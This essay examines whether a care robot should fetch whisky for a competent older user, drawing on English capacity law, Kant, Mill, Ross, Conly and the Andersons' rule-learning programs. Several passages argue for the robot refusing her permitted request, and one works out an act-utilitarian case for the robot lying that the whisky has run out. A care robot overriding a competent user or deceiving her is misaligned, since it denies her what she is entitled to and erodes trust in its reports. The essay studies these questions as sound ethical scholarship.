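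Frankfurt was writing about free will and did not propose that others should enforce people's second-order volitions. Emma may hate her drinking but hate being policed even more. Anyone who wants to overrule her can claim to speak for her better self. The robot also receives the same order whether she is a willing or an unwilling addict.

Heyman (2017), who has long criticised the argument that craving removes capacity, sets out its reasoning. If nobody willingly chooses what they know to be worse, and addicts relapse even though they want to stop, the argument goes, their drug use must be compulsive. British clergy were making a similar claim about drunkards more than four hundred years ago.

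A more careful version concerns how a person weighs the facts. Philosophy Now's *Addicts Mythmakers and Philosophers* describes how alcoholism can change the evaluation of someone who had decided not to drink, so that for a while they think drinking is fine. Emma might understand what whisky does to her while the craving makes it seem not to matter tonight. She arguably then fails the third part of the functional test, because she cannot use what she knows.

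On the other side, Savulescu and Foddy defend a "liberal" account of addiction, outlined in the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*. They treat addictive desires as strong, regular appetites and reject the claim that addiction compromises self-control. They also say we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the desire. Philosophy Now's *Can Addicts Help It* takes the middle position that addiction is real but addicts keep at least some control. Emma would show some control if she regularly put off her first drink until the nurse had left.

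The careful version also applies to too many cases. Hunger, anger and infatuation change people's evaluations too, and Jack may find his reasons for dieting less convincing when he smells chips. If every such change removed capacity, hardly anyone would have capacity when they most want something.

An English court considered a case of this kind in *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), decided by Mr Justice Hayden. PB was a 52-year-old man with lung disease, hepatitis C, HIV and brain damage from a long history of serious alcohol misuse. His supported accommodation restricted his access to alcohol, partly by not letting him go out without an escort, and he strongly resented this. The council argued that he lacked capacity to decide where he lived and what care he received.

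Hayden wrote that the presumption of capacity is as important here as the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. He argued that disagreeing with professionals is not a sign of incapacity, since many people smoke even though the medical facts imply that nobody should. A person may also fail to weigh some of the relevant information and still weigh enough to decide. But repeated harmful decisions can count as evidence of incapacity if the person makes them because they don't understand the risks or can't weigh them.

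*Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection* reports that Hayden found that PB, a man with alcohol-related brain damage, had the capacity to decide about his residence and care. In *Vice President's judgment on capacity and alcohol dependence*, the barristers' chambers 39 Essex expects Hayden's observations to apply to drug and alcohol dependence generally. If PB could have capacity, a robot should not assume that Emma lacks it because she craves a drink. But a case about residence and care does not settle whether a person can decide about one more glass late in the evening.

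In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB*, Hayden warns professionals not to let their wish for the best outcome influence the criteria for capacity. A robot's developers could easily make that mistake. If they adjusted its software until users drank less, it would probably classify users as lacking capacity too often, because every wrongly refused drink would count as a success.

### Emma's instruction at noon

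Suppose Emma, sober and worried about her health, tells the robot at noon not to bring her whisky that night, whatever she says later. At nine she asks for a whisky and tells the robot to forget what she said at noon.

Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a later episode even if they object at the time.

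The argument for holding Emma to her word is that the decision was hers. She gave the instruction because she expected to try to cancel it later, so it is useless if the robot gives in as soon as she tries. A robot that never accepted such instructions would deprive her of a way to carry out her own plans. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor may arrange beforehand to make taking it impossible.

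The case for respecting what Emma wants at nine o'clock is that she is still a competent adult, and it is her evening. At noon, a doctor's visit may have frightened her or a relative may have pressured her. Her circumstances may also have changed since then, for example if an old friend has arrived and she wants to share a drink. It is not obvious that her caution reflects her real self better than her wish to drink does. People regret abstaining as well as indulging. Mill doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should leave a person no freedom to back out.

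Under English law, if Emma has capacity at nine, her decision then mostly overrides her instruction from noon. The Act tests capacity at the time of the decision, and the duty to consider her earlier wishes applies only once she lacks it. If she is too drunk to decide, the noon instruction becomes strong evidence about her best interests, especially if she wrote it down. The legal answer therefore depends on whether she has capacity, which a robot judges poorly.

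The comparison with Ulysses also has limits. He faced near-certain death, the danger lasted only until the ship was out of earshot, and his crew would untie him afterwards. Emma's instruction is most like his if it covers one evening and then expires. "Never bring me whisky again" is much harder to defend, because a decision she made one afternoon would bind her permanently.

She could also choose at noon how to get out of it. For example, she might tell the robot that if she later reverses her instruction, it should wait an hour, ask again, and then do as she says. A craving might pass in that hour, but if she had changed her mind after careful thought, she would still give the same answer. This binds her less tightly than Ulysses was bound, but it gives weight to both of her decisions, and the robot doesn't have to work out which one reflects the real Emma. If she insists on having no way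 out, there is a reasonable case for holding her to that for a single evening, though she would be giving a machine a power she couldn't take back until morning.

### Wishes from before dementia

A person with dementia may never recover enough to confirm or regret an instruction they gave earlier. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) discussed this in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She seemed very happy with her painting, her music and her peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier and while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after the onset of dementia.

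Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished people's experiential interests, which are in enjoying what they do, from their critical interests, which are in having a life that is good as a whole by their own convictions. Margo can no longer form such convictions, but Dworkin held that the ones she had still determine what is good for her. He called her right to have those earlier convictions respected "precedent autonomy".

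Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them. Healthy people know little about what dementia will be like for them and cannot revise their instructions once they find out. Many people also do not plan their lives around a set of convictions in the way Dworkin supposed. Dementia may change someone so much that it is unclear why the earlier person should have authority over the later one.

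Suppose Emma gets sober at 70 and is prouder of it than of anything else in her life. She writes that nobody is ever to give her alcohol again. At 80 she has dementia, remembers none of this, and cheerfully asks the robot for a small sherry every evening. Dworkin's argument supports refusing, while Dresser's supports pouring the sherry as long as it isn't making her ill or upset.

Under the Act, a carer must consider the person's past and present wishes, with particular attention to written statements, but neither automatically takes priority, so the Act does not settle the dispute. Advance decisions under the Act don't apply to keeping sherry from someone, because they cover only the refusal of medical treatment.

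In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to a person's present attitudes in a related area of law. It held that someone who lacks capacity to decide about their care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report June 2026* (2026). So whether a person with dementia is content with their situation can matter legally even if they could not have made the decision themselves.

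Dresser seems to have the better case about the sherry. Emma's earlier pride deserves weight, but acting on it would mean refusing her every evening for a reason she can no longer understand.

### A framework that puts autonomy first

Sorell and Draper wrote their framework for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted the Care-O-bot for older people living alone. They assume that the user has the capacity to make decisions. They think such a robot should be designed to promote six values.

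- Autonomy is being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- Independence is being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- Enablement is having the means to realise one's goals and choices.
- Safety is being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- Privacy is being able to pursue one's goals unobserved.
- Social connectedness is regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

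When these conflict, Sorell and Draper hold that autonomy should normally prevail, even over safety, because older people are adults like any others. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but nobody thinks this entitles her to choose his friends. If an older person would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walker, the robot should not interfere. Older people should also be able to switch off the robot's prompts, so Marie could silence the reminders about the stool.

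Sorell and Draper make an exception for major harm, but they set the threshold high because a low one would let safety override nearly everything. They accept that a fall that is minor for a 45-year-old may be major for a 90-year-old, and that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes.

This works well for single events but less well for habits. One glass of whisky will probably do Emma little harm, but ten years of drinking may kill her. If the robot assesses each glass separately, the harm will never reach the threshold, but if it assesses the whole habit, it may refuse every glass. Sorell and Draper place excessive eating, drinking and smoking somewhere between a refusal to exercise and the request to be thrown off a balcony. They compare these cases to familiar conflicts in public health but do not say what the robot should do.

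They do suggest that in rehabilitation, whether a robot may press someone to do uncomfortable exercises could depend on what the person agreed to when the robot was installed. Under such an agreement, a robot might decline to fetch things that Marie could reasonably fetch herself.

Prior agreement of this kind matters, but how much depends on how freely the person gave it. Sorell and Draper point out that taking away a robot with many functions takes away all of them. If Emma must accept a no-alcohol rule to get a robot that also brings her food, her agreement is mainly evidence that she needs the food. Her agreement would count for more if she could refuse the rule and keep the robot. It would also have to be specific, since agreeing to "support for a healthy lifestyle" does not mean agreeing to go without whisky.

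### Restricting choice now to protect it later

Drawing on focus groups, Jenkins and Draper conclude in the abstract of *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (2015) that older people's autonomy can be limited in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This claim could justify far more interference. In their closing section, they more cautiously report that participants were open to such limits. Public acceptance is some evidence that a practice is tolerable, but it does not show when the practice is justified. They do not specify how large, likely or close the later gain must be.

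Without such limits, the argument can justify almost any restriction, because poor health tends to reduce what people can do and death ends all their choices. A robot could refuse Jack a burger, lock up Emma's whisky, switch off Marie's television or forbid a healthy pensioner to ski, each time for the sake of the person's future autonomy.

Sorell and Draper's own definitions limit the argument, because most bad habits threaten independence more directly than autonomy. If Marie's ulcers get worse, she may need more help, but she will still be able to set her own goals. The argument applies properly only when the habit threatens the ability to decide, so it is stronger in Emma's case than in Marie's, because heavy drinking can damage the brain. Jack's case is in between, since another stroke might or might not affect his thinking.

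The restriction would also have to be temporary. Six weeks of unwelcome exercises after a stroke may leave the patient freer afterwards. But Emma's craving may come back every evening, so the "short-term" restriction could last for the rest of her life. She would then give up this choice permanently to preserve her ability to choose, which isn't worth it if she cares about this choice.

The argument would be narrower still if it applied only when the harm was likely and serious and nothing milder would work. English law sets these conditions for restraining people who lack capacity. But even with all these limits, the argument would let a robot override a sober, well-informed Emma if her drinking were dangerous enough and a few weeks without alcohol would probably help.

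A different understanding of autonomy would stop it. If autonomy is a quantity to be maximised over a lifetime, taking some now to gain more later makes sense. If it is a person's standing to run their own life, others cannot justify overruling them by pointing to the decisions they will be able to make afterwards. Mill made one exception, for a man who sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all of it. Emma does not give up all her freedom by drinking a whisky in the evening, even if it shortens her life.

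If an adult can decide for herself, her own agreement should therefore set the limit on what the robot does. If Emma has freely agreed to six weeks without alcohol, the robot can appeal to that agreement and hardly needs to argue about her future autonomy. If she has refused, overriding her for the sake of her future autonomy is hard paternalism, however much autonomy it might preserve. Jenkins and Draper want people to negotiate the terms of a robot's use in advance, and suggest that older people could periodically review their choices about sharing information. If that review also covered restrictions like this one, Emma could say after a month whether she still agreed to it.

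## Why do duty-based ethics and utilitarianism disagree?

Suppose Emma is sober when she orders her whisky. She knows what it does to her, hasn't agreed to any limits, and is mainly putting herself at risk. The people who program the robot still have to decide whether it brings her the drink. Utilitarians and deontologists often disagree about this choice, and when they agree, they usually have different reasons.

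### Adding up one glass

An act utilitarian judges each act separately, by how much wellbeing it produces compared with the alternatives. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, applies this to a smoker who harms nobody else. A utilitarian who measures wellbeing as pleasure adds up the pleasures and pains of each option and picks the one with the best total.

The same method works for Emma's whisky. The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

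| Act | Pleasure | Expected health | Distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the drink | +3 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The health figure is an average over the glass's possible effects on her, from none to a serious bleed. Refusing scores one point higher.

But if Emma wants the whisky badly enough, she may try to get it herself, although she can't normally fetch things. Let p be the chance that she reaches the bottle, drinks, and falls. The fall subtracts 10 points and the drink its usual 2, so refusing now scores −1 − 12p, while fetching still scores −2. The two are equal when p is 1/12, or about 8%. If the chance of a fall is 5%, refusing scores −1.6 and is still the better act. If a newly polished floor raises that chance to 10%, refusing scores −2.2 and the robot should fetch the drink.

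The answer could also change for other reasons. Even with no risk of a fall, fetching the whisky is the better choice if it gives Emma more than 4 points of pleasure, as it might on her birthday, or if it harms her health by less than 4 points. Few people could say confidently whether a glass of whisky is worth 3 points or 5.

An act utilitarian must also consider every available act, and the robot could do more than fetch or refuse. Suppose it openly offers Emma half a glass, and she takes it without much fuss. If the first sips are the most enjoyable, half a glass might bring 2 points of pleasure and 2.5 points of harm. The total is −0.5, a higher score than either act in the table.

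The table has no column for Emma's decision itself. Overruling her counts against refusal only because it upsets her and might lead her to drink. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which defends a version of act utilitarianism for care machines, accepts this: "The duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed" (that is, good enough). The paper treats autonomy as a very important part of welfare, because people need to feel in control of their lives, but as one good among many. A utilitarian who agrees could raise the distress of refusal from 1 point to 4, and fetching would then score best. But the extra points would measure how much Emma minds being overruled, so they would disappear if she were too meek to mind.

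### Kant on other people's ends

A Kantian would object to the table whatever its figures were. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. People differ from things because they can choose their own goals and act on reasons. Emma's health matters, but it is up to her how many pleasant evenings to give up for it. The table treats her pleasure, health and distress as amounts that anyone who can calculate well enough may trade against one another on her behalf.

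Kant held that we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, not just to leave them alone. In the *Groundwork*, he says this involves making their ends our own as far as possible. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a translation of part of his later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), states that other people decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness. Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that nobody can do an adult good by forcing on him a benefit he doesn't want, though he makes exceptions for young children and the insane. Kant would not call it kindness for a doctor to keep whisky from Emma for her own good, even if it improved her health.

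Kant adds that we may decline to give people things that they consider part of their happiness but we do not, unless they have a right to demand them. He would therefore let a neighbour refuse to buy Emma's whisky. Emma has a stronger claim on a robot that she pays to fetch things. But if a hospital has lent her the robot for six weeks to bring meals and medicine, the hospital can more plausibly say that whisky was never part of the arrangement.

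### A duty that nobody else may enforce

On Kant's view, too, Emma might be doing something wrong. According to *Kant on Eating and Drinking*, he counted gluttony and drunkenness as vices because they violate a duty to preserve oneself as a living creature. He objected mainly to their effect on the mind. A drunk person temporarily gives up the ability to use her own powers, and someone who has overeaten is not much better off. He therefore condemned drunkenness rather than drinking, and even asked whether drinking wine almost to the point of intoxication could be excused because it makes conversation livelier. The argument applies less well to Jack's burgers, since a man can eat an unhealthy lunch every day and still think clearly.

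Emma's duty does not by itself imply that the robot should help her fulfill it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant separates duties of right, which the law can impose, from duties of virtue, which it cannot. A duty of virtue requires a person to have a certain end, and no outside authority can make someone adopt one. A locked cupboard might keep Emma sober every night, but it could not make her care about keeping a clear head.

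Anyone who wanted to enforce these duties would also have to explain where to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists others that Kant described, including duties to cultivate one's talents and to become fit for company. A robot that enforced them all would also make Emma develop her talents and socialise, for example by practising the piano and accepting dinner invitations.

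A more troubling objection is that Emma might drink herself to death while everyone respects her choices. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), a defence of laws that force people to do what is good for them, Sarah Conly argues that respect becomes "a justification for inhumanity" when we let people suffer for their bad choices.

A Kantian can reply that the people who care for Emma can respect her choices without being indifferent to them. They can argue with her, find out why she drinks, and help her if she wants to cut down. If she drinks because her evenings are lonely, finding her some company would serve an end she already has. But some people will listen to the arguments, take the help and keep drinking, and a Kantian has to accept that force would have saved a few of them. The Kantian accepts this because, if force were justified in such cases, anyone who knew more than Emma about her liver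 would have authority over her.

### Ross and the thousand and first unit

W. D. Ross thought that utilitarians and Kantians both oversimplify. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that we have several prima facie duties, none of which always overrides the others. His list includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done, returning kindnesses, distributing goods fairly, doing good, improving ourselves and not harming others.

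Several of these duties bear on Emma's order. If her robot's maker advertised a machine that fetches what its owner asks for, an unannounced exception for whisky breaks something close to a promise. The duty not to harm counts against handing her the glass. The duty to do good supports both serving and refusing the drink, because it gives her pleasure and damages her health. The duty of self-improvement gives Emma a reason to drink less, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to make her.

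Respect for autonomy comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles, alongside doing good, avoiding harm and justice. It is not on Ross's list of duties, but people who apply his method to patients usually add it, as researchers did when they programmed a version of the method into a machine.

Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. A utilitarian should break the promise, but Ross thought this was plainly wrong. The gain has to be much larger to justify breaking a promise. In the table, refusing scores one point higher than fetching. If the maker has promised Emma that the robot will bring what she asks for, one point is too little to justify breaking that promise, but the prospect of a fatal bleed tonight would be enough.

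But Ross gives no formula for deciding how much is enough, so two conscientious nurses could agree on every duty involved and still disagree about the whisky. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also questions whether allowing for the exceptions people intuitively make is a strength of his theory, since those intuitions might be mistaken.

Utilitarians have to make the same kind of judgement, though, when they decide that the drink is worth 3 points rather than 5. The table looks more exact only because someone has already made the difficult choices. It also leaves out what remains of a duty after a weightier one overrides it. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should still regret it and try to make up for it. If the robot rightly refuses Emma's order, its makers still owe her an explanation, and perhaps some other way to enjoy her evening. An act utilitarian who has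 chosen the higher total owes her nothing more, unless giving it would do more good.

### A duty not to serve her

So far, the deontologists have mostly taken Emma's side and the act utilitarian has mostly taken her doctor's. But it is easy to find deontologists who would refuse her the drink and utilitarians who would bring it, so the theories don't seem to disagree because one cares about autonomy and the other about health.

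A deontologist who puts the duty not to harm above all others could hold that nobody may give people something likely to injure them, however much they want it. Doctors reason this way when they refuse to prescribe a dangerous drug a patient has asked for. On this view, the chance p makes no difference, because if Emma falls on her way to the bottle, the fall results from her own act, not the robot's. If p were 50%, refusing would score −7 and fetching the whisky −2, so a utilitarian would fetch it, while this deontologist would still refuse.

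The obvious objection is that Emma asked for the whisky. In his discussion of suicide, Kant cites the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that no injustice is done to a willing person. If the duty not to harm covers only harm that wrongs someone, it doesn't apply when Emma makes an informed request, and the robot may serve her. But few people think that a request excuses every kind of help, and Kant did not think that being willing to die made suicide permissible. The question is then how serious the harm must be before Emma's consent no longer excuses helping her. One glass of whisky is very far from that point, though the tenth in an evening may come close to it.

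Even a strict version of this duty restricts only what the robot does with its own arm. It does not justify locking the cupboard or stopping a visitor from pouring, though this limit helps Emma little because she depends on that arm.

### Mill's calculation

Mill was a utilitarian and said he would not rely on any abstract right to liberty. His harm principle still forbids forcing an adult to do something for her own good. He argued for it using an idea of wellbeing that is broader than the one in the table and based on the "permanent interests of man as a progressive being".

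In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Against Autonomy*, a review of Conly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mill says that people who choose their own plan of life use all their faculties. They must observe, predict, judge, and hold firm to their decisions. A person might stay on a good path without doing this, but Mill thought she would be worth less as a human being. If the robot overrules Emma every evening for five years, it harms her by much more than a point of distress each time, because she also loses practice in running that part of her life. Mill also says that a sensible person's own way of living is right for her because she chose it, even if another way would be better in the abstract.

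Mill's claim that people know their own feelings best also makes it doubtful that anyone else could fill in the table correctly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who supports nudging, raises a similar worry about Conly in Reason's *A Paternalist Worries About Paternalism*. Someone who sees you order dessert may think you will regret it, but you may care more about the pleasure than about the effect on your health.

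These considerations support a general rule of letting competent adults decide, even if breaking it would turn out better on some evenings. The philosopher R. M. Hare explained how a utilitarian can follow such a rule. As *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* summarises him, people with full information and plenty of time should work out which act has the best consequences. But in everyday life people have neither, so they should keep to rules that generally produce good results. Hare would want a carer who feels sure that tonight is an exception to hesitate, because she is probably mistaken.

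This supports a strong rule but not an absolute one. Coons and Weber report in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on paternalism that critics of Mill make this complaint, and Gerald Dworkin argues in an early paper that utilitarian reasons can establish only a presumption in favour of liberty. If good studies showed that people like Emma lived longer and said they were happier when someone withheld their drink, a utilitarian would have to give up the rule for them.

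In his review, Dworkin suggests reading Mill as saying that liberty is part of a good life, not only a means to one. Conly answers that restricting liberty may sometimes be the best way to promote it overall, much as Jenkins and Draper argued about autonomy. Dworkin replies that we can honour a value as well as promote it. Someone who honours honesty, for example, will not lie even to prevent two other people from lying.

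Dworkin's reply would protect Emma's choice to drink whisky, but it removes most of what made Mill's defence utilitarian. If nobody may overrule Emma however much wellbeing she loses, then others have a duty not to overrule her, which Kant could also have said. Mill's utilitarian arguments give a robot's makers good reasons to distrust their own estimates, but they do not show that those estimates could never justify a refusal.

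### Conly's case for coercion

Conly also starts from consequences, but she thinks they justify much more coercion. She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways and that telling them so hardly helps. Smokers know smoking is dangerous, and most of them wish they had never started, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote. She also thinks philosophers have failed to find a clear line between voluntary and involuntary choices, or between informed and uninformed ones, because these are differences of degree. In her view, the only real test of an intervention is whether it does more good than harm.

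She would allow coercion only if it meets four criteria.

1. The activity conflicts with the person's own long-term ends, and not merely with ends that someone else would like her to have.
2. The coercion works. It has to stop the activity, and stopping the activity has to bring about the intended benefit.
3. The benefits are greater than the costs, including the psychological costs.
4. No other measure would give a better balance of benefits over costs.

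Conly is writing about laws, and she does not want individuals to interfere with one another. She also does not want to ban alcohol, because she thinks its benefits outweigh its dangers and that Prohibition in the United States showed how hard it is to stop people from drinking. She would ban cigarettes, but she would have restaurants serve smaller portions of fried food rather than ban it. A robot that followed her policies would refuse to fetch cigarettes, but it would bring Jack a smaller plate of chips and probably pour Emma's whisky.

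Her criteria might still support refusing a drink to Emma in particular. Prohibition failed because people found other ways to get alcohol, but Emma may have no other way, so her robot's refusal could be far more effective than a national ban. The refusal would still have to serve Emma's own long-term ends and be worth the misery it caused her.

The clearest success for Conly's position is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants. The city first spent a year asking restaurants to stop using them voluntarily, but overall use did not fall. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them dropped from 50% to less than 2%. Customers lost nothing they cared about, because nobody particularly likes the taste of trans fats and other oils cook just as well. A robot could do something similar for Jack by frying his chips in a healthier oil and telling him so. Hardly anyone would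 object, but this solves few of the hard cases. For example, no healthier substitute for Emma's whisky would taste the same and have the same effect on her.

Despite the order of the nine interventions, Conly's fourth criterion implies that a utilitarian cannot assume a robot should always try the milder-looking one first. Conly points out that education and persuasion have drawbacks too, and that people might sometimes rather be stopped than "constantly hectored". Marie might mind one firm refusal to fetch her water less than a month of reminders about walking.

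Dworkin objects that Conly's examples treat health as if nearly everyone ranked it above their other goals. He lists people who don't, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and athletes who take risky drugs to perform better. Doctors also let competent patients refuse any treatment, even when refusing is bad for them, and Dworkin doubts that someone who judges only by consequences can justify a right to refuse.

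Conly can answer part of this, because she accepts that enjoyment is also a long-term end and that skiing can be worth the risk of a broken neck. But accepting this makes her theory much less useful to anyone who wants to overrule Emma. If Emma says, after thinking about it, that she would rather drink whisky and live a shorter life, then drinking doesn't conflict with her ends, and coercion fails the first criterion.

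The case is harder if Emma has tried to stop five times and says she wishes she could. *Against Paternalism* argues that force would still be disrespectful. If a friend wants to quit smoking and you throw away his cigarettes while he protests, you have not respected him. Conly replies that judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful. She compares such a person to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and whom anyone would stop. But that man, like the walker on Mill's bridge, is mistaken about a fact, whereas Emma already knows what is in her glass. Conly is right that five failed attempts are evidence about what Emma can do alone, but they are also a reason to ask her what help she wants. If she accepted that help, force would be unnecessary.

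### Goodin's preferred preferences

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher who has defended utilitarianism elsewhere, argues for paternalism in terms that sound closer to Kant's. According to the Australian Parliamentary Library's *The 'nanny state' and freedom of choice* (2011), he thinks officials may interfere only when the stakes are high or the decision is more or less irreversible, and only if interfering serves the person's own preferences better than her choice does. Someone may have a surface preference for a cigarette and a deeper preference for staying alive. People also have what he calls "preferred preferences", which they would rather act on than the ones that move them. His example is a smoker who wants to quit but can't. On Goodin's view, a policy that makes smoking harder for her respects her own priorities.

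Goodin's standard example of an irreversible decision is starting to take an addictive drug. His argument would therefore apply best when an owner who has never smoked asks the robot for a first cigarette. It applies less well to Emma, who has been drinking for years and whose next glass commits her to nothing new. Although eating a single burger is not irreversible, Jack's diet is a stronger case because another stroke could be.

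As with appeals to Emma's better self, anyone who dislikes her choice can claim that she has a deeper preference against it. Goodin rules out interference when officials are convinced that a person is acting on her real preferences, but this leaves the officials to decide what those are. In a comment on the article, one of its writers, Luke Buckmaster, cites a survey in which almost 90% of Australian smokers wished they had never taken up the habit. Such regret is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smoker can wish she had never started and still not want anyone to stop her tonight. A reader suggested letting smokers opt in to restrictions on buying cigarettes, and for a robot this is the better idea. If Emma prefers her preference for sobriety, she can give the robot an instruction like the one she gave at noon.

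### Warning her without lying

Despite this disagreement, both theories hold that before the robot fetches or refuses, it should tell Emma the truth about any risk she might not know about. Mill, Kant and Ross would all want this, and so would Conly, who says that the ideal way to save people from mistakes is to inform them. A utilitarian values the warning because it takes little effort and lets Emma correct her own errors, while a Kantian values it because it gives her what she needs to choose her ends well.

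They also agree, though less firmly, that the robot should not lie. Suppose it told Emma that the whisky had run out. A Kantian would reject this whatever it achieved, because it steers her decision by keeping the facts from her. Ross thought that lying breaks an implied promise, since people who talk to each other normally commit to telling the truth. Conly says little about lies to individuals, but she criticises nudges as manipulative and would rather remove an option openly.

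An act utilitarian compares the expected results of lying and of refusing honestly. If Emma believes the lie, she drinks nothing and feels no distress at being overruled, so the lie scores 0, compared with −1 for an honest refusal. Suppose that finding out would lower the score by 20 points, because she would also stop believing what the robot tells her about her pills. The lie is then worse than the honest refusal only if the chance that she finds out is above 1 in 20. If the chance is 1 in 50, an act utilitarian would conclude that the robot should lie.

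This would be an uncomfortable result for a single carer who can lie convincingly. A mass-produced robot is different because its makers would be programming the same lie into every unit. If each of 1,000 owners had a 1 in 50 chance of catching the lie, someone almost certainly would, and once the news spread, all 1,000 would have reason to doubt every warning their robots gave. So a utilitarian who designs care robots has a strong reason to make them honest, even if she would sometimes tell Emma a kind lie herself.

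## Can the boundary be written as a rule for a machine?

Ross expected people to judge for themselves which duty matters most in each case. A robot's programmers need something more exact when respecting Emma's decision conflicts with protecting her health. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked on this problem for more than a decade. They asked ethicists to judge individual cases, then used a program to find a general rule that fitted the judgements. Their main example is a patient who refuses medication, so their rules need some adjusting before they apply to drinking whisky.

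### From judged cases to a rule

The Andersons started with a utilitarian program called Jeremy, which added up how pleasant or unpleasant each option would probably be for everyone affected. They switched to prima facie duties because such a sum could justify killing one person to save five.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The method has five steps.

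1. An ethicist picks a case in which experts agree on what the worker should do.
2. The ethicist scores both actions on three duties, which are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.
3. The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's, one duty at a time.
4. It looks for a general rule that picks the right action in every case so far.
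5. The ethicist tries the rule on new cases and refines it where it goes wrong.

This dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The Andersons trained MedEthEx on four of them. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) reports that the resulting rule gave correct answers in the other 14. Answers counted as correct if they matched the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist, who had also supplied the answers for training. The result shows that a rule learned from a few cases can reproduce these experts' opinions, but it gives no independent reason to think the opinions are right.

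*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents software that does the same for other dilemmas. A GenEth rule consists of clauses, each setting minimum differences between two actions' scores. One action is preferable to the other if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause.

GenEth starts with minimums so low that every action is preferable to every other. It reverses each case the ethicist enters to get an example of a wrong answer, then raises the minimums until the rule accepts no wrong answers. If the rule then rejects a right answer, GenEth adds a clause that accepts it. When the ethicist judges two cases with identical scores differently, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or widen the scale of an existing one.

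### The medication rule

Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a pill and the patient refuses. The robot can notify an overseer or stay silent. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, by Anderson and Anderson, gives the rule that GenEth produced for this choice. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. Each difference is the score for notifying minus the score for staying silent, so a positive harm difference means that notifying prevents harm. The robot should notify the overseer if any of these clauses is true.

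1. The harm difference is at least 1.
2. The benefit difference is at least 3.
3. The harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

The table applies the rule to three refusals. Scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| What the refusal costs the patient | Notify | Stay silent | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
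| A little comfort | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Stay silent |
| A large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |
| Harm to health | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |

When the patient loses only a little comfort, the harm difference of 0 and the benefit difference of 2 are too low for the first two clauses, and the autonomy difference of −2 is too low for the third. Simply adding the differences would not distinguish this patient from the one who suffers harm, because both rows add up to 0.

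The third clause makes sense once one swaps the actions. Subtracting the scores for notifying from those for staying silent changes (0, 2, −2) to (0, −2, 2), which meets the clause, so staying silent is preferable.

These three refusals and their reversed versions are enough to produce every number in the rule, whichever cases the Andersons used. The benefit threshold is 3, for example, because 3 is the lowest whole number that excludes the patient who loses a little comfort. The threshold only separates two examples and doesn't measure how much benefit justifies going against someone's wishes.

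GenEth guarantees that its rule fits the training cases, but not that the rule gives sensible results in other cases. Suppose notifying is worse than staying silent on all three duties, with differences of (−1, −1, −1). These differences meet the third clause, so under the rule, notifying is preferable. But comparing the actions in the other direction gives (1, 1, 1), which meets the first clause, so staying silent is preferable too. The rule therefore treats the two actions as equally good, even though notifying is worse on every duty.

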